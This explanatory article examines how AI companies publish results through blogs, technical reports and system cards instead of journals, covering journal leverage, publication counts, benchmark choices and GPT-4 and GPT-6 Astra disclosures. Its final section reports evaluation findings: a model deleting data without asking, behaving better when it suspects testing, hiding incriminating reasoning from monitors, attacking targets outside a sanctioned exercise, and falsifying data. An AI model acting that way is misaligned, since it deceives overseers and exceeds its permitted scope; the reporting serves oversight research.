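# AI Results Released Through Technical Reports and Company Blogs Instead of Journals

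## How AI results are made public, and where a journal can intervene

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now announce most of their strongest results in blog posts and technical reports they publish themselves. Technical reports look like scientific papers, with methods, tables and references, but no outside editor decides whether to accept them. A company that releases a model often adds a system card, which describes the model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Shorter versions are usually called model cards.

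The older way to publish AI results is through peer review, in which a journal or conference asks independent experts to assess a manuscript and accepts it only after they have reported. Peer review is mainly a check on quality, but it also gives the journal some power over the authors. Because the journal can refuse a paper, it can set conditions for accepting it, such as publishing the code or leaving out a hazardous detail. These conditions matter a good deal for biological AI models, which learn from data such as protein structures or genomes and then predict or design molecules or sequences. Some research on these models is dual-use, meaning that it is legitimate but its results could also help someone cause serious harm.

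### From internal use to journal article

Suppose a company trains a model that predicts how strongly a candidate drug will bind to a protein. Training produces a large file of numbers, called the weights, and anyone who has the weights and the accompanying code can run and modify the model. For the first few months, only the company's chemists use it. Managers decide who gets access, outsiders may not know the model exists, and the company can still reverse any decision it has made about sharing it.

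Executives then decide to launch the model as a product on a website, where customers submit molecules and get predictions back. The weights stay on the company's servers, so the company can turn a customer away, block certain queries or close the service, but it cannot take back predictions that customers have already saved. This is one form of managed access, in which a developer gives a model, data or methods only to users it has checked, or only through a service it controls.

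Posting the weights for download is a much bigger step, because the company can later delete its page but not the copies other people have made. Most participants at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025) recognised that a decision to share data or tools openly is effectively irreversible. Some worried especially about code repositories such as GitHub, where anyone can copy a project and build their own version.

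A blog post usually accompanies the launch. The company controls the wording and can edit the post later, but by then competitors know that such a model is possible and roughly how well it performs. A technical report may tell them much more. The company also decides how much the report explains, but once it publishes enough detail for a competent rival to rebuild the method, the method is permanently public, even if the company never releases the weights.

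The company may also post its report on a preprint server, where anyone can read it without waiting for peer review. Computer scientists mostly use arXiv, and biologists mostly use bioRxiv. The authors decide when to submit the report and the server screens it lightly, but once it is posted, the authors have less control over it than they had on their own website. arXiv's help page *Withdrawing an article* says that a withdrawal only adds a new version with a notice, and readers can still open the earlier versions in full. bioRxiv's *Preprint withdrawals* (2023) describes much the same practice, with removal in very rare cases, such as a copyright violation or information that endangers the public.

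Next, the researchers might submit the work to a conference. One of the main conferences in machine learning, the branch of AI whose systems learn from data, is NeurIPS, the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems. Its organisers and their reviewers decide which papers to accept. In its handbook for authors and reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) allows authors to submit work they have already posted as a preprint, and tells reviewers not to look for the preprint. People may therefore have been reading a paper for months before acceptance gives it a mark of approval.

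The journal article comes last, and the journal's editors decide whether to publish it. Publication is about as permanent as any step in this process, since even a retracted article normally stays online with a retraction notice.

The company doesn't have to take all of these steps, or take them in this order. It could launch, publish the blog post and release the preprint in one morning, and never contact a journal editor. Anthony Gitter, a computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the National Academies workshop that many people who build these tools "don't care about publications and have completely sidestepped this entire process".

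### What a journal does with a manuscript

Magdalena Skipper, the editor in chief of *Nature*, describes the journal's review process in *Lifting the curtain on editorial decisions* (Skipper, 2021). Staff editors with research experience read each submission first and reject papers whose evidence does not support their claims well enough. They send the rest to outside referees, typically two or three, and more for work that spans several disciplines. The authors revise the paper and the referees review it again, sometimes raising new questions, and this can go on for several rounds. Referees can request any change, but the editors make the final decision, and only they can make a change a condition of acceptance.

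Journals also have rules on code and data, and these differ. PLOS Biology's *Code Availability* requires authors to make the code behind their findings public on publication, unless specific legal or ethical restrictions prevent it, and expects them to give editors and reviewers access from submission. *Science* requires data and code to be in the paper or in a permanent public repository, with exceptions for reasons such as security, according to *Leveraging metrics to drive data sharing at the Science journals* (2025).

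Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, has a less clear position. Its *Our Code Policy* requires a statement of what code is available, where, and on what terms, and "strongly encourages" public release without requiring it. Referees may ask to see the code, and the *Nature* journals require authors to submit it for review. Yet under the same policy, submitting a paper implies that the authors will make all relevant new code freely available to any researcher. An editor could cite the policy either to insist on release or to treat it as optional. The policy covers code, software programs and macros but has no provision on weights, which are the most expensive part of a large model to reproduce.

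Editors can also allow less openness. PLOS Computational Biology's *Code Availability* lists dual-use concerns as an acceptable reason to restrict code, subject to the editors' assessment, and lets authors supply the code on request in such cases.

How well these measures work depends on when the journal enforces them. Under a policy that *Science* adopted in February 2011, authors had to provide data and code to readers who asked for them after publication. Stodden and her co-authors requested these materials from the authors for a random sample of 204 papers published after the change, and obtained them for 44%. By then, the editors could no longer withhold publication to make authors comply.

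Referees are also limited in what they can find out. Retraining a large model takes a computing cluster and a budget that few referees have, and journals do not normally expect it of them. NeurIPS accepts that submitted code may not run as it stands because it needs specialised hardware, and it does not require reviewers to read the supplementary material. PLOS Medicine's *Code Sharing Guidance* notes that the journal's code-sharing rule does not change how reviewers assess a manuscript. Reproducing other people's results is mostly a separate job from refereeing. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* sets up a track for reproducibility papers that the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has already accepted.

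A referee of the drug-binding model could still ask for a harder test, try the model if the company gave access, or notice that the test molecules look too similar to those in the training set. But the referee would normally have to rely on the company's account of what the training data contained and how the training run went.

Outsiders often cannot learn what a journal asked for. Skipper writes that *Nature* does not comment on why it rejected a paper or confirm that it received one. If a company dislikes an editor's conditions and withdraws its paper, there may be no public record of the disagreement.

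### Machine learning's long quarrel with journals

Machine learning had largely moved away from journals before the present AI companies arrived. In October 2001, fourteen years before the founding of OpenAI, forty members of the editorial board of the journal *Machine Learning* announced that they had resigned. Among them were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's systems. In their letter, which Jordan (2001) sent to colleagues in *Leading ML researchers issue statement of support for JMLR*, they objected that an institution paid $1,050 a year for unrestricted access to articles that could have circulated free on the internet. They supported the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which had started in the spring of 2000, was free to read and let authors keep their copyright.

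The publisher, Kluwer (2001), replied that *Machine Learning* had been the field's premier venue for 15 years and rejected over 55% of submissions. Neither side opposed refereeing, and the resignation letter lists rigorous peer review among the traditional duties that JMLR would keep up. The editors objected to a publisher coming between authors and readers and charging for access.

The same dispute recurred in 2018, when Springer Nature was preparing to launch *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a subscription journal, in January 2019. Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University, who had signed the 2001 letter, coordinated a pledge not to submit to, review for or edit the new journal. Retraction Watch's *Thousands boycott new Nature journal about machine learning* (2018) reports that the signatories thought adopting it as the field's outlet of record would be "a retrograde step". More than 2,500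 researchers had signed by 9 May, according to Times Higher Education's *Machine learning scientists protest as Nature moves into field* (2018). The journal replied mildly that it respected their position and thought it could "co-exist" with arXiv and open-access journals by connecting different fields, according to The Next Web's *Here's why thousands of AI researchers will boycott a science journal* (2018).

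These researchers could sign because they could publish elsewhere. *How many preprints have actually been printed and why* (2023) points out that in computer science, papers at the top conferences count for more than journal papers. It also cites a count for 2017, in which 23% of papers at top computer science conferences were on arXiv, and their authors had posted 56% of those before or during review. Only about one conference paper in eight was therefore posted that early. NeurIPS now has reviewers treat arXiv papers and formally published ones alike when they ask whether recent work by others undercuts a submission.

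Conferences referee submissions and reject most of them. The NeurIPS main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 valid submissions (24.52%), according to *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). Wei, Holt and colleagues argue in *Position* (2025) that submissions to the leading conferences are growing faster than the supply of qualified reviewers.

Even a conference with plenty of reviewers is badly placed to bargain over a release. At NeurIPS, authors answer their reviewers in writing but may not submit a revised paper during that exchange, and the decision is based on the original submission. That leaves little room for the long negotiation an editor at *Nature* can conduct. The conference encourages authors to submit code but does not require it. Under its code of ethics, models with a high risk of misuse should come with safeguards. The programme chairs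 can reject a paper on ethical grounds, but they reserve this for extreme cases, and the ethics reviewers cannot reject papers themselves.

Biology, by contrast, kept the journal as its main venue. Gitter told the National Academies workshop that publishers largely drive the traditional path, on which an AI model typically comes out only with the final paper, while authors drive a newer path, on which it may come out at any stage. Biologists are also used to journals setting conditions. Many journals require researchers to deposit their sequences in a public database such as GenBank before publication, and workshop participants suggested extending that kind of requirement to computational work. Unlike the language-model field, which had mostly given up on journals, biology therefore loses a check it still uses when a model's developer skips them.

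### Release leverage

Release leverage is a publisher's ability to change what a developer makes available, to whom or when, by setting conditions for publication. It can widen or restrict access. An editor uses it by making a company publish its code, or by persuading the company to keep a dangerous dataset for vetted users. Much of the good that peer review does is not release leverage. For example, a referee who gets an inflated accuracy figure corrected improves the paper, but doesn't change the model or who can use it.

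Four questions help to establish how much release leverage a journal had in a particular case:

1. Was the model or result already available when review began?
2. What did the journal ask for?
3. Did the release change?
4. Could the developer have gone without the journal?

A journal can negotiate only over what the developer hasn't yet released, so timing is the first thing to consider. If a company posted the weights of its drug-binding model in January and submitted the paper in March, referees could still get it to add the training code or another safety test, but they could not undo the release of the weights. Review after release can widen access to a model but can hardly narrow it. It also matters what the company released. If it had only made the model available through a website, the journal could still negotiate over the weights.

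A company that publishes its code a month after a referee asked for it may have planned to do so from the start, so the timing alone doesn't show that the journal influenced the release. Dated documents and published referee reports are better evidence of a journal's influence than anyone's later account.

It is hardest to judge whether the developer could have managed without the journal, because that did not happen. A university group needs papers for jobs and grants, so it will usually accept a lot of demands from an editor. A company with paying customers can instead put its report on its own website the next day. Some companies still submit to journals, presumably because a paper in *Nature* impresses the scientists they hope to hire or sell to. An editor's influence over such a company depends on how much the company cares what those scientists think.

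## How much AI companies publish, and why they hold back

More than half of AI unicorns, start-ups valued at over $1 billion, have never led a scientific paper, according to *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a preprint that Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted on bioRxiv in July 2026. Ioannidis, a Stanford professor, has long questioned whether other scientists can reproduce published medical research, and he now asks how anyone can check what AI companies claim. Others in the field think the finding mostly reflects how the business works.

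### Counting the start-ups' papers

The team listed 317 AI companies that had been unicorns between 1998 and 2025 and searched for publications with a company researcher as first or last author. The first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it, so this rule leaves out papers where a company only helped. *Valgono miliardi, ma non pubblicano ricerche* (Grasso, 2026) reports that the search found 2,077 publications, including 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, 166 of the companies (52.4%) had none.

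Sixteen of the other 151 companies produced 59.9% of the papers, about 78 each, while the remaining 135 averaged about six over the whole period. The same sixteen received 92% of the citations. OpenAI alone received 39.4%, Megvii, a Chinese facial-recognition company, received 26.6%, and Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models, received 6.9%.

In 2025 these companies led 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers, or about one in 1,000. That is a small share, but the 317 companies are also a tiny share of the institutions that do AI research. If the team counted the 950 papers by the same rule as the companies' all-time total of 2,077, nearly half of that total came out in 2025, which would count against the idea that start-ups are publishing less. More strikingly, only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers, although many employees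 presumably do no research.

The study covers only start-ups, so it leaves out Google and Meta. It also excludes papers on which company researchers appear in the middle of the author list, and blog posts and technical reports on a company's own website. The total of 317 also depends on what counts as an AI company. The data firm PitchBook counted 372 AI unicorns in March 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

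The study counts preprints as publications, so a company that posted everything on arXiv and submitted nothing to journals would look like an active publisher. The study is therefore a much better measure of whether companies publish at all than of whether they avoid journals. Two thirds of the papers these companies did publish went through peer review, presumably including review by conferences.

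### Google and the other large developers

Google publishes far more than OpenAI or Anthropic. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. Google, including its AI research arm Google DeepMind, had 969 papers, more than any of the universities. OpenAI had 64 and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had 62. Meta also had 64, but the team did not collect papers from Meta's website and says it probably underestimates the companies' research for that reason.

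These counts are rough. OpenAlex, the open research database that supplied most of the data, contained no Anthropic papers, so Strauss and colleagues took them from the company's website. They also noticed that their data lacked an OpenAI paper with about 13,000 citations, while the OpenAI papers they did count had 17,709 in total.

They found some evidence that public AI research declined across these institutions between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. The content of the papers may have changed more than their number. Daniel Zhang, who helped set up an index of AI developers' transparency, said in early 2024 that big technology companies still published a lot of papers, but that the papers had become less likely to reveal how the most advanced models work (Albergotti, 2024, *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*).

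### The tests that companies advertise

When a company launches a model, it usually announces the model's scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and it chooses which scores to show. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) manually recorded every benchmark mentioned in the main announcements of 139 model releases in 2025. The releases came from 11 developers, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. They counted different sizes of the same model as one release, and small variations in scoring as one benchmark. Developers highlighted no benchmarks in 27 of the releases and 231 different benchmarks across the other 112.

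Few of these benchmarks are widely used. Of the total, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's releases, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements studied. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5%, and the fifteenth in 16%.

Some of this is innocent, since the sample includes models that generate images, audio or video, and a programming test would have little point for them. Developers also need new benchmarks once their models score nearly perfectly on the old ones. Still, someone choosing between two chatbots will often find that the companies have published scores on different tests, and can't tell whether either left out a test on which its model did badly. A journal referee can insist on the missing comparison, but the reader of a blog post has to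 run the test or wait for someone else to do it.

Companies describe the same test inconsistently. LiveCodeBench was built to measure programming ability, but developers presented it that way in only 53.7% of the releases that used it. DeepSeek and Mistral sometimes called it a test of reasoning, and xAI once listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Developers had also helped create 36 of the benchmarks they used to score their own models. OpenAI highlighted ten that it had made.

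Criticism of a benchmark seems to do little to discourage its use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of that year's mentions of the test came after the report. A journal's referee might also have missed the problem, but its editor could at least have made a company using the test acknowledge it.

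Baack and colleagues left out system cards and technical reports, which may contain many more results, so their figures describe what companies advertise rather than everything they disclose. They also write that comparisons between models have largely moved from peer-reviewed papers to press releases and blogs. This is plausible, but data from a single year can't show a change over time.

### Speed and secrecy

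Companies and their defenders give several reasons for publishing little, and the most obvious is speed. Grasso notes that start-ups work to deadlines and that peer review can take months. Baack and colleagues report that NeurIPS and two other leading conferences usually publish papers five to six months after the submission deadline. The 11 developers they studied averaged about one release a month in 2025, so a company could easily have replaced a model before its reviewed paper came out.

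But speed only explains why a company would skip the journal, since it could still post a preprint. The 166 unicorns with no papers didn't post preprints that met the study's rule either. Perhaps their engineers didn't have time to write anything up, but faster refereeing wouldn't solve that problem.

Secrecy explains more about companies' publishing choices than speed does. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it much harder for its researchers to publish. The report relied on seven current and former staff, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The fullest retelling, *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية* from the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad, reports that generative AI papers the company considered "strategic" had to wait six months and that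 several managers had to approve a paper before publication. That wait is about as long as the delay a conference would cause, so speed can't have been the company's main concern.

One current researcher could not imagine Google releasing its transformer paper today, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. The 2017 paper described the neural-network design on which nearly all current language models depend, including OpenAI's. Executives would understandably not want to help a rival in this way again.

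Researchers also said that DeepMind held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. One unpublished paper apparently found Google's Gemini less capable and less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4. Such a paper would embarrass Google without giving competitors a useful technique. DeepMind also stopped a paper on security flaws in ChatGPT because it might have looked like an attack on OpenAI. A person close to the company told the newspaper that DeepMind does not block security research, and that it gives other companies time to fix a flaw before making it public.

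This kind of filtering can mislead readers of the papers that do appear. If managers remove unflattering results before peer review, the published record will be too favourable to the company even if referees assess every remaining paper well, because they never see the missing results.

By February 2024, leading AI companies were already asking employees to keep their advances secret, and in some cases to stop publishing altogether, according to Albergotti. When he asked the chief executive of one major company whether it would publish its discoveries, the executive looked at him as if he were mad. Meta was then the exception to this secrecy among the large companies. In January 2026, Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* still described companies as withholding research they might once have shared.

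It is hard to say whether secrecy has worked. Google's Gemini 3 beat its competitors in late 2025, but by August 2026 Google's models had fallen behind the best American models and some open Chinese ones, according to Fortune (2026). Google's publication limits did not secure a lasting lead, but nobody knows how the company would have done without them.

Google later loosened its limits on what former staff may say about the company. In October 2026 Andreas Kirsch, a senior researcher who had just resigned, posted a clause from a confidentiality agreement he had signed at DeepMind and wrote that it "forbids any criticism forever". IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that on 3 November Google said it had stopped applying such clauses to new employees after they leave. Existing contracts did not change, though an executive told staff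 that Google would not enforce the clause against people who had left. Outsiders know about the publication limits only because current and former staff described them to a newspaper, so these contracts affect how much outsiders can learn about unpublished papers.

### Patents, recruitment and safety

A drug company can publish the structure of a new molecule and still stop competitors from selling it if it holds a patent. Patents help AI companies much less, according to people in the field whose views Grasso summarises. Google patented part of the transformer, and the rest of the industry used the design without paying. A patent on a training method is presumably also hard to enforce, since a rival can use the method on its own computers without anyone noticing.

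An earlier study of health start-ups led by Ioannidis found 425 papers from 18 current unicorns, MedCity News reports. That is about 24 per company, compared with six or seven in the AI study. The difference is consistent with patents making publishing safer, but it may also reflect health companies' need to convince doctors, or differences in how the two studies counted authorship.

Companies have recently become more secretive because competition grew after ChatGPT showed how much money there was to be made. Weak patent protection doesn't explain the change, since patents protected AI methods just as poorly in 2017, when Google published the transformer paper. But once a company believes an idea is valuable, weak patents make secrecy the natural way to protect it.

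The need to recruit researchers ought to push companies to publish more. For about a decade, technology companies attracted academics partly by promising that they could keep publishing, and one researcher who left DeepMind after the new limits said that being unable to publish ends a research career. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at Zeki, which collects data on where AI researchers work, noticed that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with the tighter rules and thought the rules might have made the lab less attractive.

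Their own figures give reason to doubt this. Of the people who left DeepMind over 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, the largest share, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Yet Anthropic had told Albergotti in 2024 that it withheld its findings on what its models can do and how to improve them. Researchers who cared mainly about publishing are unlikely to have moved there in such numbers. They might have gone for the pay, the safety research or the better models. Publishing probably still matters to some of them, especially those with academic careers to maintain. In the unicorn study, 38% of the company authors also held a post at a university or research institute.

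Safety doesn't seem to explain much of what companies have withheld. Anthropic said in 2024 that it published all its safety research and held back the rest of its research for competitive reasons. DeepMind does cite safety in defence of how it handles security flaws, but only for flaws that others still need to fix. David Evan Harris, a Berkeley researcher whom Albergotti cites, argues that people can download an open model and disable its safety features. That is a good argument for keeping weights private, but not for withholding a paper on how a company tested the model. The safety argument for withholding papers is stronger for biological models, since a paper may itself contain dangerous details.

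Safety made up a larger share of company papers (16%) than of university papers (12%) in data from Strauss and colleagues, who worry more about what that research leaves out. Only 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk topics such as medicine, misinformation or persuasion. Strauss and colleagues suggest that companies have little reason to study harms that might hurt sales. This may be right, but only 6% of university papers dealt with these topics, even though universities had no products to protect.

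### Papers or releases that others can check

In February 2015, Ioannidis criticised the blood-testing company Theranos in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* for keeping its research from other scientists, as Salon's *Why “stealth research” is the bane of scientific inquiry* (2022) recounts. Theranos claimed that it could test for hundreds of diseases with a few drops of blood, and investors valued it at about $10 billion before it turned out to be a fraud. Ioannidis has a similar concern about AI companies, and asks how anyone can tell whether a company's claims are real if it documents nothing.

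The comparison with Theranos is only partly fair, because millions of people can try a chatbot and notice when it fails, whereas patients could not check a blood test that way. Outsiders also can't check an AI model that a company uses only in its own laboratories. Ioannidis's complaint is stronger for products that outsiders have less access to.

Those who point to incentives don't deny that papers are useful, but they say an AI company earns little by publishing an advance and may lose a good deal. The unicorn study gives them some support. It found essentially no correlation (0.017) between a company's valuation and its number of papers, which suggests that investors don't value companies more for publishing. Ioannidis and his colleagues accept that a company may legitimately choose to protect its technology, and that whether it has any duty to publish is debatable. But in the earlier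 health study, according to Healthcare Dive, they argued that showing data privately to investors or regulators is no substitute for open scrutiny. That seems right to the extent that investors are judging whether a company will make money, since Theranos persuaded them for years that it would.

Another reply is that the venue matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for independent experts to test its claims. People at Hugging Face talk about the "blogification" of research, in which companies announce models in posts and technical reports and release code or data outside academic channels. Moonshot AI, a Chinese unicorn in the study, put the weights of its Kimi K3 model on Hugging Face in 2026, so anyone with enough computing power can now test it.

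By this standard, the industry looks much more open than the unicorn study suggests. Of the 139 releases that Baack and colleagues examined, 94 had available weights, another ten were fully open source, and 35 were closed. But a simple count of releases overstates the industry's openness, because the leading American companies tend to keep the details of their most capable models secret.

Releasing a model's weights also lets outsiders check only some of what a referee might ask about. They can rerun the tests the company reported and try the ones it left out, but they normally can't tell what data the model was trained on. A model trained on the test questions will get high scores without being any better at the underlying task. To rule this out, the company has to release its training data or describe it in detail. A good journal paper or technical report can include that description, but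 for a technical report the company must be willing to provide it without an editor asking.

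## GPT-4 and the system card: company documents in place of papers

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it chose not to describe the model's training data in any detail. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has an abstract, charts, tables and references like a scientific paper. It contains a lot of information about how well the model performed but very little about how OpenAI built it.

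### What OpenAI reported and what it withheld

OpenAI tested GPT-4 on exams written for people. On a simulated American bar exam, the model scored 298 out of 400, around the 90th percentile, while its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 got 86.4%, against 75.2% for the best system from any other developer. OpenAI also had people compare GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's answers to 5,214 prompts without telling them which model wrote each answer. They preferred GPT-4's answer 70.2% of the time.

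OpenAI reported GPT-4's bad results, including a rating below the 5th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, and a lower score than the best specialised system on DROP, a reading test. It also checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data, scored each exam again without the questions GPT-4 had already seen, and reported the lower of the two scores. Parts of a benchmark called BIG-bench had got into the training data by accident, so OpenAI left BIG-bench out of the results. A good referee would ask for checks like these, but readers have to take OpenAI's word for them because they can't search the training data.

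The most interesting scientific claim in the report is that OpenAI could predict some of GPT-4's performance before it finished training the model. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and it falls as the developer spends more computing power on training. OpenAI trained a series of much smaller models by the same method, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and fitted their losses to the equation

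L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the final loss, C is the computing power used in training, a and b describe how the loss falls as C grows, and c is the loss that would remain however large C became. OpenAI extended the curve to GPT-4 shortly after the training run began and reports that the prediction was very accurate. A similar method, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power, predicted how often GPT-4 would solve certain Python programming problems, although GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest ones.

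Another laboratory would struggle to check this because OpenAI gives the form of the equation without the fitted values of a, b and c. Its chart shows the point for GPT-4 on the curve, but it measures computing power only as a fraction of GPT-4's own, so readers cannot tell how much GPT-4 used.

OpenAI stated in its GPT-4 report that it would give no further details of the model's size or architecture, hardware, computing power, dataset construction or training method. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that OpenAI mainly wanted to keep rivals from copying its work quickly. He presented safety as a reason for secrecy about more capable models in the future, so it probably had little to do with what OpenAI left out of this report.

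Researchers who needed the missing facts had to guess them. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), from the same month, criticizes the report for omitting almost all the details needed to understand the architecture, and tries to estimate the model's size from the chart. One calculation implied about 28 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text, when the largest dataset reported until then had 1.4 trillion.

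### The GPT-3 paper

Three years earlier OpenAI had disclosed much more. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, has a table of eight models, ranging from 125 million parameters, or weights, to 175 billion. For each model it lists the number of layers, the amount of text processed at each training step and the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at a step. OpenAI trained each model on 300 billion tokens. It did not release GPT-3's weights, but a rival with enough money could use the paper to try to build a similar model.

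The GPT-3 paper also went through peer review, for the NeurIPS conference of December 2020. OpenAI had already posted the preprint in May, months before the conference, so it published those details by choice and not because reviewers demanded them. By 2023 it no longer wanted to disclose as much.

A conference would have had little power to make OpenAI disclose more about GPT-4. At launch, OpenAI made the model available through ChatGPT and opened a waiting list for developers who wanted to build products on it. NeurIPS might have rejected a paper that left out so much, but the rejection would have come months later and done the company little harm.

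OpenAI said it was committed to independent auditing and planned to give more technical details to third parties, who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. A journal editor normally decides how much a paper must disclose, but OpenAI would choose its own advisers and could ignore their advice.

### How the system card grew

The GPT-4 report came with a system card. Researchers at Google had proposed model cards in 2019 as short notes on what a model was for and how well it worked for different groups of people. OpenAI's card was mostly about harm, including risks related to bias, disinformation, privacy and cybersecurity. It described how experts had tried to get harmful output from the model and what the company had done to reduce the risks.

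Sometimes a card has to cover more than one set of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Readers need to know about these safeguards, as well as the underlying model's capabilities, to understand what the public can get from the model.

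Current system cards are very long. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September with the most capable model the company had broadly released, runs to tens of thousands of words. It has results on harmful requests, attempts to trick the model, medical questions, factual errors, deception, biology, hacking and the automation of AI research, followed by a long description of safeguards. The section on data and training is only a few short paragraphs. In it, OpenAI discloses little more than that it used diverse datasets, filtered them and trained the model to reason before it answers. The company is about as secretive about data and training as it was in the GPT-4 report.

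Companies also correct their cards after publication. In the first version of its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic wrote that it had trained only on the public training questions of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract puzzles. It had actually trained on a mixture of the public training and test questions. The mistake didn't invalidate the corrected scores, which came from a separate set that Anthropic hadn't trained on, but it is the kind of error a referee would worry about. Many corrections are much smaller. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered one score from 70.7% to 70.6% and changed "model card" to "system card" on page 13.

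Anthropic lists these changes at the front of each card, roughly as a journal prints corrections, though a journal's editors can require them.

### Three claims about GPT-6 Astra

How far a reader can trust a system card depends a lot on the claim. Anyone with an account could test some of OpenAI's claims about Astra, but only people inside the company can test others.

Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. Under the company's rules, a model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal.

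OpenAI's own staff ran the most relevant tests. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, and the supervising experts weren't allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts found that this copy of the browser lacked some normal protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. In a separate test, it developed an attack on a protected operating system within 12 hours.

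In its own tests, the security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges. These results are good evidence that Astra is much better at hacking than Sol, but weaker evidence that it meets the Critical definition. That claim depends mostly on OpenAI's own experiments.

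OpenAI withheld the names of the browser and the operating system because their users might still be exposed, which seems reasonable. It reported the flaws to the software's maintainers, who can at least confirm that the flaws are real. Other outsiders could try the four public hacking benchmarks in the card, though they would presumably need special access, since the ordinary version of Astra has safeguards against this kind of work. Astra scored 100% on one of those benchmarks, ExploitBench, but OpenAI warns that the score may be inflated because the model has memorized old flaws. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different one it had memorized.

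OpenAI's rules require safeguards for a Critical model even inside the company. Using that label therefore committed OpenAI to extra safeguards, which makes its claim about the model's hacking ability somewhat easier to believe, even though a company might exaggerate that ability to impress customers.

OpenAI also claims that Astra behaves better than Sol when it works on its own. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its programming assistant, and had each model redo the last step, while a third model simulated the computer systems involved. OpenAI's monitoring software then looked for misbehaviour and graded it from 0 to 4. Level 3 means something a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags at level 3, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Neither model received any at level 4.

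The difference is probably too large to be chance, but there are other reasons for caution. Astra's written reasoning showed signs that it thought it was being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, and a model might behave better when it suspects a test. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model's reasoning showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than Sol.

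The other problem is harder to remove. OpenAI says it identified misbehaviour by judging the model's reasoning, but elsewhere in the card it reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the fall in flags could therefore come from Astra revealing less of its misbehaviour, and a referee would surely have asked how much. OpenAI does tell readers to consider the results alongside the limits of its monitoring, but outsiders can't investigate further because the tasks, the monitor and the simulated workspaces are all private.

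No outside group reran this test, but two examined related behaviour. One, the UK government's AI Security Institute, put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where internet access appeared to have been switched on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

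Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate doesn't provide substantial evidence either way, because Apollo had only three days for testing and Astra often mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated.

The third claim, about medicine, is much easier to check because anyone with access to Astra can ask it the same questions and compare the results. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a public test of answers to clinicians' questions, compared with 60.5 for Sol. Longer answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowers its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

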